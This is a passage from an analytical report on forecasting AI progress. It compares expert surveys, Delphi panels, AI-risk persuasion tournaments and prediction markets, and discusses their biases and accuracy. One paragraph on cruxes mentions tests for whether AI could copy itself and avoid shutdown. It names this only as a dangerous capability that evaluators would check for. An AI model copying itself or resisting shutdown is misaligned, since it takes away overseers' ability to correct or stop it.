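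Even if every AI expert responded, surveys would still be biased by who becomes one. People who expect AI to matter a lot are more likely to work on it, and the effect is probably strongest at the companies building the most advanced models. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Staff see new models earlier than outsiders do and may know more, but they also chose to work there, and many have a financial interest in the company's success. The survey can't show how much each of these factors contributes to the gap.

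Some of its other comparisons are even harder to interpret. More than half of the staff thought AI could do at least 80% of their current jobs by 2030, while only 5% of American workers thought the same of theirs. But the two groups do different jobs, and writing software is unusually easy to automate.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found a similar divide in interviews with 25 leading researchers. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Twenty-five interviews are too few to estimate what share of the field holds each view, but they help show where researchers disagree. Participants mostly agreed that AI agents would progress from assistants to autonomous developers of AI, but disagreed about what would happen after that.

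### LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, created the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to try to fix several of these problems. The panel began in June 2025 with 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The same people answer new questions every month, so the organisers can tell whether a shift in the forecasts comes from panellists changing their minds or from a change in who responds. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave, from April and May 2026, in which panellists returned to a topic from the first wave.

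*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of surveys whose organisers drew up lists of the kinds of computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers a government might consult. Each question comes with resolution criteria and, usually, past data. For uncertain quantities, panellists give a median and a range, such as the 25th and 75th percentiles. They also explain their reasoning in writing, and part of their pay depends on accuracy under a proper scoring rule. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

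Only 57 of the 1,640 industry professionals on the lists took part (3.5%), and 96 of the 881 policy researchers (11%). The organisers gave more weight to answers from under-represented groups, and their main conclusions did not change. But weighting can only correct for characteristics that the organisers can observe, such as someone's field. It won't help if the engineers who expect the fastest progress are also too busy to fill in surveys.

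The background data can introduce errors too. Panellists forecasting the share of American working hours assisted by generative AI saw a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper, but a later version implied about 4.1%. The experts' median forecast for 2030 was 18%, and it is impossible to know how much higher it would have been with the better figure.

LEAP's most useful finding may be that the total variation in forecasts came about equally from uncertainty within each expert's forecast (49%) and disagreement between experts (51%), across all questions that allowed panellists to express uncertainty.

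For example, suppose half of the experts forecast a score of 20 and the other half 40, each with a standard deviation of 10. The variance within each forecast is 10², or 100. The two central estimates each lie 10 points from their average of 30, so the variance between experts is also 100. The combined variance is 200, which gives a standard deviation of about 14. A minister who consults only one of these experts will hear a range that is too narrow, and may not learn that half of the experts would have given a different central estimate.

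The experts disagreed widely on some questions. A quarter of them gave AI a more than 81% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. But computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers did not differ systematically, which suggests that a planner can't capture the range of opinion just by inviting one person from each profession.

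### A question about the panel itself

Many people, including the organisers, have misdescribed the question behind one of LEAP's most quoted results. Panellists read accounts of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress by the end of 2030. The organisers then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the closest match to the world. The average expert's answer was 23%. The report originally presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

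Two outside readers spotted the problem, and one of them worked out how much it could matter. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it does not, 20% of the panel will choose it anyway. The expert's best forecast of the panel's vote is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

This is the best answer under a squared-error score, which LEAP used. If the organisers had scored the absolute error instead, the best answer would have been 20%, the vote in the more likely case. Respondents with the same belief about AI can therefore answer 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on how they interpret the question and how the organisers score it.

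The calculation also works in reverse. An expert with those views of the panel who answered 23% would put the chance of rapid progress at about 4%, while someone who gave the same answer but trusted the panel to be unanimous and correct would put it at 23%. Readers can't tell from the answer alone what a respondent believes. At least one superforecaster on the panel also admitted to having misread the question.

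The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the average expert's forecast of the share of panellists who will choose "rapid". The organisers defended the question, saying that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas a vote gives a definite result for scoring and paying forecasters. They also pointed out that this was only one question and that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. That seems fair, but this question was also the closest to what most readers wanted to know.

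The critics also objected to the scenarios, because even the slow one included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, so panellists who expected less progress had no suitable option. A better design would first ask panellists for their own probabilities, then ask them to forecast the panel's vote, and score only that forecast.

### Giving better forecasters more weight

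AI Impacts gives every respondent's curve equal weight. The statistician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, the classical model, which weights experts by how well they do on test questions whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four bands. Over 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers to fall in these bands, from lowest to highest.

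The analyst measures the mismatch as I = Σ s ln(s/p), where s is the share of answers that fell in a band and p is the expected share. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To find it, the analyst compares 2NI, where N is the number of questions, with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff.

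Here are three invented experts, with a cutoff of 0.05.

| Expert | True answers in each band | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 77% |
| Emil | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.105 | 1.8 | 23% |
| Farah | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0% |

Farah's ranges were the narrowest, but half of the true answers fell outside them. If the three put the chance of some AI capability by 2035 at 30%, 60% and 90% respectively, an equal-weighted average gives 60%. The classical model gives 0.77 × 30% + 0.23 × 60%, or about 37%.

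The evidence for the method comes mostly from engineering, health and environmental risk. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when the same questions were used to set the weights and test the result, which is an easy test to pass. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure combining calibration and information. This advantage came from narrower ranges, since performance weights did worse than equal weights on calibration alone.

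Robert Clemen had earlier tested performance weights by leaving out one test question at a time, and found no clear advantage for them. Cooke objected that this procedure was biased against performance weighting. Murphy and colleagues note that a simple median performs quite well in many settings, so the extra work of weighting may not always be worthwhile.

Suitable test questions are also hard to find for AI. Questions about next year's benchmark scores are too closely related to count as separate tests, and skill on them may not carry over to forecasting the automation of every occupation. LEAP's organisers plan to examine how panellists' short-term accuracy relates to their long-term forecasts, which would be a good basis for deciding whether to use weights. Until then, it seems safer to publish the equal-weighted result next to any weighted one.

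### What to use a survey for

Surveys are good at settling questions about opinion. The AI Impacts results show that some people who work in AI worry about human extinction, though people used to claim that none did. This is true whether or not 5% is a good estimate of the risk. Surveys can also show a planner how far experts disagree, and the written reasons can show why. If two groups disagree because one expects robots to stay expensive, the planner can watch the price of robots.

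Expert surveys are much less reliable as a source of a single date, especially for events that respondents have had no chance to practise forecasting. AI Impacts itself recommends treating its numbers as rough estimates. A planner who needs a date should look for one that stays about the same when the question is worded differently, and the dates for full automation in the 2023 survey do not. For a quantity with a good data series, a survey is most useful for finding reasons the trend might break. A later section covers how accurate the panels' forecasts have been.

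## Does the Delphi method improve on a plain survey?

The Delphi method adds further rounds to a survey and gives participants feedback on the group's answers and reasons between rounds. This takes much longer than asking once, so it is worthwhile only if the feedback makes the forecast more accurate or produces something else that a planner can use.

### How a Delphi study works

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the joint opinion of a group of experts without the drawbacks of a meeting. Gordon (2016) explains in *The Delphi Method* that in a meeting the loudest voice may win, and people hesitate to drop an opinion they have stated in front of colleagues. Anonymity lets panellists change their minds without losing face. With controlled feedback, the organisers decide what passes between panellists. They collect the arguments and rewrite them neutrally, so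 eloquence and rank count for less.

The classical Delphi method starts with an open question, and the organisers merge the replies into a list of possible developments. In the second round, panellists estimate, for example, when each development will happen. The organisers calculate the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers, and ask anyone outside that range for reasons. Everyone then sees these figures and the reasons, and answers again. The process repeats until the answers stop changing, and the median of the last round is the group's forecast. Many studies skip the open round to save time.

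Suppose five experts estimate the year when AI will answer half the letters sent to a national tax office without a human checking the replies.

| Panellist | First estimate | After seeing reasons | After seeing only the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2031 | 2030 |
| B | 2030 | 2032 | 2031 |
| C | 2032 | 2035 | 2032 |
| D | 2038 | 2038 | 2035 |
| E | 2050 | 2045 | 2041 |
| Median | 2032 | 2035 | 2032 |
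| Middle half | 2030–2038 | 2032–2038 | 2031–2035 |

In the third column, the organisers passed on A's point that a trial system already handles simple letters and E's point that the law requires an official to approve every reply. Three panellists had not thought of the law, so they moved their dates later. In the last column, the organisers showed only the median, and everyone moved halfway towards it. The panellists agree more closely in this version, although they learned nothing about tax offices.

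### The 1964 forecasts

The method became widely known through Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), which looked up to fifty years ahead. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war and future weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one of four questionnaires sent about two months apart. Forty-two of the respondents were RAND staff or consultants, and the others included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

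When the organisers repeated a question, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. The final ranges were still wide. They spanned about as many years as remained until the event was expected, so an event expected in 2000 would have a range of about 1988 to 2024.

Some of the narrowing may have come from clearer questions. The automation panel estimated when a machine would "comprehend" standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half ran from 1985 to 2025. After the organisers explained that the machine only had to respond to printed questions, the median was 1990 and the range was 1984 to 2000. This gave the panel a workable definition, which no machine met by 2000. Gordon and Helmer's summary of the world in 2000 left out the definition and referred only to "sophisticated, high-IQ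 machines", the phrase that Muehlhauser later found so hard to score.

Gordon's own list of the study's successes includes oral contraceptives, organ transplants and the desalination of sea water. The failures include fusion power, weather control, general immunisation against infectious diseases and a human landing on Mars. Gordon does not always hold the forecasts to their dates. He counts automated translation as a success, but the 1964 summary forecast that translating machines would be improving worldwide communication by 1984, which was long before they worked well.

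The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, well below an extrapolation of past growth. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The panel also expected about 8 billion by 2100, but Bauman (2020) points out in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* that the world had nearly reached that number 80 years early. The panellists were right that growth would slow, but they expected it too soon.

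Helmer (1977), in *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, cites a more favourable check by Robert Ament. Of the events that earlier Delphi forecasts had given, say, a 60% chance of happening by the time of the check, about 60% had happened. But Ament published in 1970, so his check provides little evidence about the forecasts for 1984 or 2000. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes a less favourable review of another Delphi study, from 1969. The study's forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become disillusioned with the project.

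### Is the agreement real?

Lists of successes and failures can't show whether feedback helped, because they include no comparison group that answered without it. In *Delphi Assessment*, another RAND report, Sackman (1974) argued that feedback probably did not help. After looking at about 150 Delphi studies, Sackman concluded that agreement among participants came from "manipulated group suggestion". Organisers also chose "experts" without a repeatable procedure, and in many cases the experts' answers were indistinguishable from those of laypeople. Sackman wanted governments and companies to stop using Delphi until experiments had validated it.

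Sackman acknowledged that he had suggested, not proven, that most Delphi results were unreliable. He also judged Delphi by the standards for a good psychological questionnaire and did not systematically compare it with other forecasting methods. But Gordon and Helmer had already conceded part of the criticism. They wrote that feedback exerts a "milder form of anonymous social pressure" than a meeting does, and that they should have pressed dissenters harder for their reasons.

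Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, reviewed the experiments that make the missing comparison.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of people who never interact | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Their earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), counts two ties in the second row. It also finds no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured group methods.

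If Delphi made no difference and each study without a tie were a coin toss, Delphi would beat plain averages in 12 or more of 14 studies less than 1% of the time. It would beat ordinary discussion in five or more of six studies about 11% of the time, so the evidence that it beats discussion is weaker. Rowe and Wright nevertheless think Delphi's advantage over discussion is larger than its advantage over plain averages, and describe Delphi groups as only "somewhat more accurate" than plain averages.

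The counts do not show that feedback caused the improvement. In some experiments, people who answered again without seeing anyone else's answers did as well as Delphi groups or better. Most of those Delphi groups had received only an average, as in the last column of the tax-office example. Rowe and Wright had compared panellists who received no feedback, averages or other people's reasons. Accuracy improved most in the group that saw reasons. Its members changed their forecasts less often than members of the other groups, but their changes tended to be in the right direction. Sackman's worry about conformity therefore seems most justified when organisers feed back only averages, which is also the cheapest way to run a Delphi study.

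Most of the participants in these experiments were students, often answering factual questions such as the diameter of Jupiter. People who know nothing about a subject have little reason to resist the group's average, even though it is an average of guesses. In one experiment with computing company staff and naval personnel, both groups became more accurate over successive rounds on questions from their own field and less accurate on questions from outside it. This suggests that experiments with students may understate how well Delphi can work with experts. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, addressed the reliance on factual questions by asking students and graduates for short-range predictions. Delphi worked at least as well on these as it had on factual questions.

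For a practical study, Rowe and Wright recommend 5 to 20 experts from different specialities, about three rounds, and feedback that includes everyone's reasons. Even people who give the same date may have different reasons for it. Larger panels cost more and may add little, since experiments found no clear differences in accuracy among groups of 3 to 11 people.

### Two long arguments about AI risk

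Many people who forecast the risks of AI have a position to defend, unlike students guessing the size of Jupiter. Two projects by the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether structured discussion would reduce disagreement among such forecasters. Neither was strictly a Delphi study, because participants argued with each other directly.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Specialists and superforecasters estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and engineered or natural diseases, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade each other. Those who succeeded earned money. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few people changed their minds. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups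 disagreed most about AI.

Some participants who replied to the announcement blamed the format. One waited more than a week for feedback, had forgotten the subject by the time it arrived, and found it hard to connect with a dozen "mostly anonymous usernames". Another wanted calls in which people could question each other's assumptions. Anonymity and written exchanges protect a Delphi panel from domineering speakers, but they can also leave people with little reason to read each other's arguments carefully.

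Tournament participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement about AI risk probably comes from general outlook rather than beliefs about AI. The most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. The organisers also collected forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050, which will show whether people who are accurate over two years are also accurate over decades. A later section covers the first results.

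In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with a smaller group, in what it called an adversarial collaboration. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks in discussion with 11 "concerned" specialists. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. The participants wrote to each other and held video calls, which addressed some of the complaints about the XPT.

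| Median forecast | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small movement was partly due to outside events. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. In any study that lasts for months, researchers can mistake the effect of news for the effect of discussion.

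The Forecasting Research Institute found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. The median sceptic had also done 80 hours of work, and the median concerned participant had done 31. Both groups also expected very capable AI, giving about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

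They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups put fairly similar chances on AI causing extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

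Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030. The participant would lower the estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it did not. These average out to the present forecast:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

The event would move this forecast a long way, but there is an 80% chance that the participant will only become slightly more worried.

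One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Funders still have a reason to pay for such tests, because both groups said the results would affect their forecasts. Near-term economic effects, which often come up in arguments about AI risk, were weak cruxes.

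### When Delphi is worth its cost

If the median participant's hours were typical of the group, the adversarial collaboration took about 1,200 hours in total. Twenty-two experts spending 44 minutes each on a LEAP survey would take about 16 hours. A planner who only needs a rough number should start with the survey and perhaps ask people to answer again after reading each other's reasons. A slow Delphi study is especially risky for questions about AI capabilities, because new models may come out between rounds.

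The extra rounds are easier to justify when the planner needs a list of priorities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used Delphi in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2021) to ask experts which questions and methods researchers in the field should work on first. High-priority topics included how to check forecasts that have not fully resolved, how to make forecasts useful for decisions, and how good measures of AI performance are. No later outcome could prove such a list right, so well-argued agreement among the people who will do the work is a reasonable goal. Some horizon scans, covered later, also use Delphi-style voting to shorten long lists of possible developments.

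Ratings of policies need more care. In 1964 the automation panel scored ten responses to unemployment, such as retraining and a shorter working week, for effectiveness, desirability and the chance of adoption. The three sets of scores were highly correlated. That may be because governments do adopt good policies, but panellists may also have assumed that the measures they liked would work. Gordon suggests that the three kinds of question may need different experts, because someone who knows the technology may know little about politics.

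Delphi is also useful for defining terms, because discussion can expose different readings of the same word. Gordon describes a study in which 28 specialists from 12 countries agreed on standard definitions of low back pain, so that researchers could compare how common it was in different places. A panel could likewise define "serious AI incident" before anyone forecasts the number of incidents.

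When people disagree, the most useful result is often a set of cruxes, the specific questions on which their disagreement depends. Rowe and Wright warn against adding rounds to force agreement between panellists who have sound reasons for different forecasts. A planner can instead prepare for both outcomes and pay for the tests that each side says would change its mind.

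## When are prediction markets and forecasting platforms informative?

People on prediction markets and forecasting platforms can change their forecasts at any time, without waiting for the next round as they would in a Delphi study, and anyone can look up the current forecast. How informative that forecast is depends on the question, how many people are forecasting it and how soon it will be resolved.

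### From a price to a probability

A typical prediction market contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose it costs 62 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain 8 cents by buying it, while one who puts the chance at 50% expects to gain 12 cents by paying 38 cents for the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event does not happen. Trades like these move the price until the two sides balance, and observers read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance.

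*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) recounts a debate among economists about how a market's price relates to its traders' beliefs. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz showed that, under a common assumption about attitudes to risk, the price equals the average belief weighted by the traders' budgets. If a trader with $100 thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and a trader with $300 thinks it has a 40% chance, a contract that pays $1 if it happens will be priced at 50 cents, even though the simple average of their beliefs is 60%.

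Charles Manski showed that if traders care only about expected profit, the price is only a loose guide to their average belief. Suppose they all have equal budgets and bet everything. At a price of 60 cents, buyers put up 60% of the money, so 60% of the traders must believe the chance is above 60%. The price doesn't show how far above 60% their beliefs are, or how far below it the other traders' beliefs are, so the average could be anywhere from 36% to 84%. Researchers therefore can't establish from theory alone that a price is a good probability, and have to compare prices with outcomes.

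Forecasting platforms have no price to interpret. Metaculus scores forecasters over the whole time a question is open, so people who reach the right answer early do better. It pools forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight, and rich forecasters have no extra influence. But most Metaculus forecasters earn only points and reputation.

### Markets against pooled forecasts

The best comparison of the two approaches is an experiment within the IARPA tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or to "prediction polls", where they stated probabilities alone or in teams. They forecast 261 events over two seasons. Random assignment matters because people who choose to trade may differ from people who choose to answer polls.

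Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But according to Penn Almanac, a University of Pennsylvania publication, team polls were the most accurate method of all when the researchers pooled them with an algorithm that gave more weight to people with good track records. The market's apparent advantage therefore depended on giving careless and careful poll forecasters equal weight. A market already reduces the influence of people who know little, since they can stay out or lose their money.

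The experiment ranked traders by their earnings, so it does not show how well polls would do against an exchange where people bet millions of dollars. A follow-up, *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), compared small groups of proven forecasters with larger crowds. The small groups did better in both markets and team polls, with no clear difference between the two systems. For someone who can choose the forecasters, finding good ones seems to matter more than choosing between a market and a poll.

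### How accurate recent prices have been

The two largest exchanges are Kalshi, which a US federal agency regulates, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared their performance in the 2024 US elections with that of statistical models based on opinion polls. Both exchanges beat every model on the national presidential race, and Kalshi also beat every model on the state and Senate races. But on control of the House of Representatives, a trader who followed the polling website FiveThirtyEight's forecasts would have made 32 cents per dollar staked against Kalshi's prices and 40 cents against Polymarket's. These results come from one election, in which the state outcomes were closely related.

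Clinton and Huang examined more than 2,500 political markets from the same election cycle, with less flattering results. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports that they found 93% of markets on PredictIt, a smaller exchange that limited bet sizes, predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. A Kalshi spokesman told DL News that the method "completely misunderstands prediction markets". The percentages are hard to compare if the exchanges listed different contracts. If every contract on an exchange cost 67 cents and the prices were perfectly calibrated, the favoured outcome would occur in 67% of cases. An exchange with easier questions could reach 93% without any more skill.

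Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, tested calibration more directly, using 353 million trades on 429,000 contracts. For each topic and distance from the outcome, Le fitted

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b ln(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the price and P is how often the event happened. If a is zero and b is 1, prices are calibrated. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%. Applying Le's slopes for Kalshi to a contract priced at 70 cents, and ignoring a, gives these chances.

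| Topic | 12–24 hours before the contract closes | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 78% | 81% |
| Sports | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 70% | 76% |
| Finance | 70% | 73% |
| Weather | 68% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 68% | 69% |

Prices a day ahead are near the right probability for most topics, while those more than a month ahead are usually too close to 50%. Le estimates that about half of the variation in the slopes is noise, so they are too imprecise to use as exact corrections to a price. Le has no separate category for AI, which could resemble politics, finance or neither.

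Comparisons on economic questions give mixed results. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir) cites a Federal Reserve study in which Kalshi's forecasts of inflation and growth were at least about as accurate as those of professional forecasters. But *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* (Karvetski) found that superforecasters beat Polymarket on 25 central bank interest-rate decisions, with an average Brier score of 0.102 against 0.126. Karvetski works for Good Judgment Inc, which sells the superforecasters' forecasts, and 25 decisions is a small sample. Markets can also fail to beat simple methods, and *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) cites Dudley and Magdaleno's study of infectious-disease forecasts as an example.

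In an older analysis of its own questions, Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI. Critics called this near chance, while Metaculus replied that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. Always answering 50% would do worse, but if 30% of the events happened, always answering 30% would do about as well. The score alone is therefore weak evidence of skill. Metaculus forecasters did better on questions about quantities.

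Metaculus forecasts also tend to be too high. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) looked at 775 questions that resolve at a fixed time, such as who will win an election. The average forecast was 38%, but only 31% of the events happened. On 798 questions whose resolution time could vary, the average forecast was 37%, but only 26% of the events happened. A question such as "Will a lab release this model by December?" can resolve early if the answer is yes, but it can't resolve as no until December, so forecasters who want their points soon have a reason to overstate the chance. Technology questions are more likely to have a variable resolution time. The two sets of questions covered different subjects, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

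### Money locked up for years

Traders have to pay for a contract now and may wait years for the payout. Suppose a contract on an event in 14 years has a 50% chance of paying $1, and a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere. The contract is worth

0.50 × $1/1.04^14 ≈ $0.29.

The opposite contract is also worth 29 cents to this trader, but the two together cost $1, because one of them must pay $1. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% will therefore probably not trade, and the price need not fall to 29 cents. At a price of 50 cents, the contract is worth buying only for people who put the chance above 87%, and worth betting against only for those who put it below 13%.

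This problem is worse for unlikely events. If a contract on an event costs 10 cents, a trader who is certain the event won't happen can bet against it for 90 cents. Getting $1 back after 14 years is a return of less than 1% a year. If the trader could earn 4% interest elsewhere, betting against the event would be worthwhile only if its price were above 42 cents. A few enthusiasts could therefore keep the price of a far-fetched event much too high. Traders can sell early, but only if someone else is willing to tie up money instead.

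Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. If the price stays around 50 cents and the exchange pays 4% on the position's current value, the contract is worth the full 50 cents to the trader in the example. It is worth only about 37 cents to someone who expects to earn 7% a year in shares. The interest also shrinks if the price falls. A trader who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and sees the price halve then earns interest on $250 instead of $500.

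In February 2026, when Maresca studied the policy of paying traders interest, no market lasting more than a year and a half had both opened and resolved since the policy began. Maresca therefore simulated markets with language models as traders, varying only the waiting time and the interest while keeping the traders' information the same. Lengthening the wait from four days to two years increased the pricing error by only 0.72 percentage points, and paying interest removed about 83% of that increase. In the two-year markets, interest raised the share of the traders' wealth in the market from 17% to 62%, compared with 75% in the four-day markets.

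Page and Clemen's study of 1,787 real markets had found much larger errors, of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. Part of the difference may be that distant events are also harder to predict, an effect that Maresca's design ruled out. But simulated traders may be more rational than people, and two years is much shorter than 14. Interest probably makes markets more useful over a year or two, but not reliable over decades. Metaculus doesn't tie up forecasters' money and can ask about more distant events, such as the arrival of AGI, but forecasters may still wait decades to learn their scores.

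### Thin trading and manipulation

People trade billions of dollars on prediction markets each month, but that total is a poor guide to how actively any one contract is traded. About 90% of Kalshi's trading volume is sports betting, according to Asterisk (2026), and Le found that the median Kalshi contract had only 47 trades. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* attributes the poor accuracy of Kalshi's six-day markets on individual House districts to low volume.

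Trading volume varies just as much among AI contracts. About 7,400 traders exchanged $5 million on which company would have the best model at the end of June 2026, according to the tracking site Struct. The same month, a set of five contracts on how high the best model's score would be by December had attracted $95,000 in total and $38 in the previous 24 hours, according to Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* The second question is arguably more useful to a planner because it is about how good AI will be rather than which company will be ahead.

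Someone who wants a forecast on an unpopular question can pay for an automatic market maker, a program that always offers to trade. In Robin Hanson's design, a trader who moves the probability from p0 to p1 gains b × ln(p1/p0) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) if it does not. This pays the trader for improving the logarithmic score, and b sets the size of the payments. If b is $1,000, raising the probability from 50% to 70% earns $336 if the event happens and loses $511 if it does not. A sponsor who starts this market at 50% can lose at most $693. In the follow-up experiment by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, this kind of market was more accurate than one where traders had to find each other, especially on questions with little activity.

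A thin market is also cheap to manipulate. In the subsidised market above, if the true chance is 50% and nobody trades back, someone can push the price to 80% at an expected cost of only about $220. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with a stake in AI companies may want to influence public beliefs about AI timelines, and that thin markets on distant questions are particularly vulnerable. In a busy market, other traders can profit by correcting the price. Leech and Yagudin suggest in their IFP article that markets with millions of dollars at stake should usually be safe.

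### Trading on inside knowledge of AI releases

Employees of AI companies often know a release date before the public does. In December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. The company released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, The Information reported. Before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. OpenAI later fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets.

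In May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged a Google engineer with using confidential company data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket. The alleged trades took place over less than two months in late 2025.

To estimate how common such trading is, Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets for unusually large, well-timed and profitable bets. The flagged positions won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in unusual profits. Some of that high win rate probably comes from the selection, since positions were flagged partly for being profitable. They acknowledge that they can't rule out coincidence.

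Insider trading can make a price more accurate, and Polymarket's chief executive has defended it for that reason. But the information often arrives too late for a planner to use. All 13 accounts in the browser case opened within 40 hours of the launch. In a military example, one of the suspicious accounts placed its first bet about 71 minutes before news of a US strike on Iran broke, when the contract's price implied a chance of only 17%. Ordinary traders may also leave if they expect to lose to insiders, which would make the market thinner. Kalshi now plans to ask for employment details from people who want to trade certain sensitive contracts (Finance Magnates, *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales*).

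### Disputes over what happened

Clear resolution criteria matter even more when money depends on them. On Polymarket, disputed outcomes go to a vote by holders of a digital token called UMA. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) put the total trading volume of events with disputes at about $972 million, which includes all trading on those events, whether or not they were resolved correctly. Critics quoted in Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* say that large token holders have an incentive to influence the outcomes of markets they have bet on.

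When a vote decides how a market resolves, the price reflects both what traders think will happen and how they expect the vote to go. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the voters have a 10% chance of getting the answer wrong whether or not it happens. A contract that pays $1 if the market resolves "yes" is then worth 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10, or 82 cents.

AI contracts often avoid disputes by relying on a public leaderboard, but this narrows the question. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* gives the rules of a 2025 contract that used the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes on their answers. If Google and xAI had tied for first, Google would have won because its name comes first alphabetically. The rules also specified whether to adjust scores for writing style. Anyone can settle such a contract, but it only shows which model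 users prefer in a chat window, and the model that is best at research or most dangerous may be a different one.

### Interest rates and data centres as forecasts

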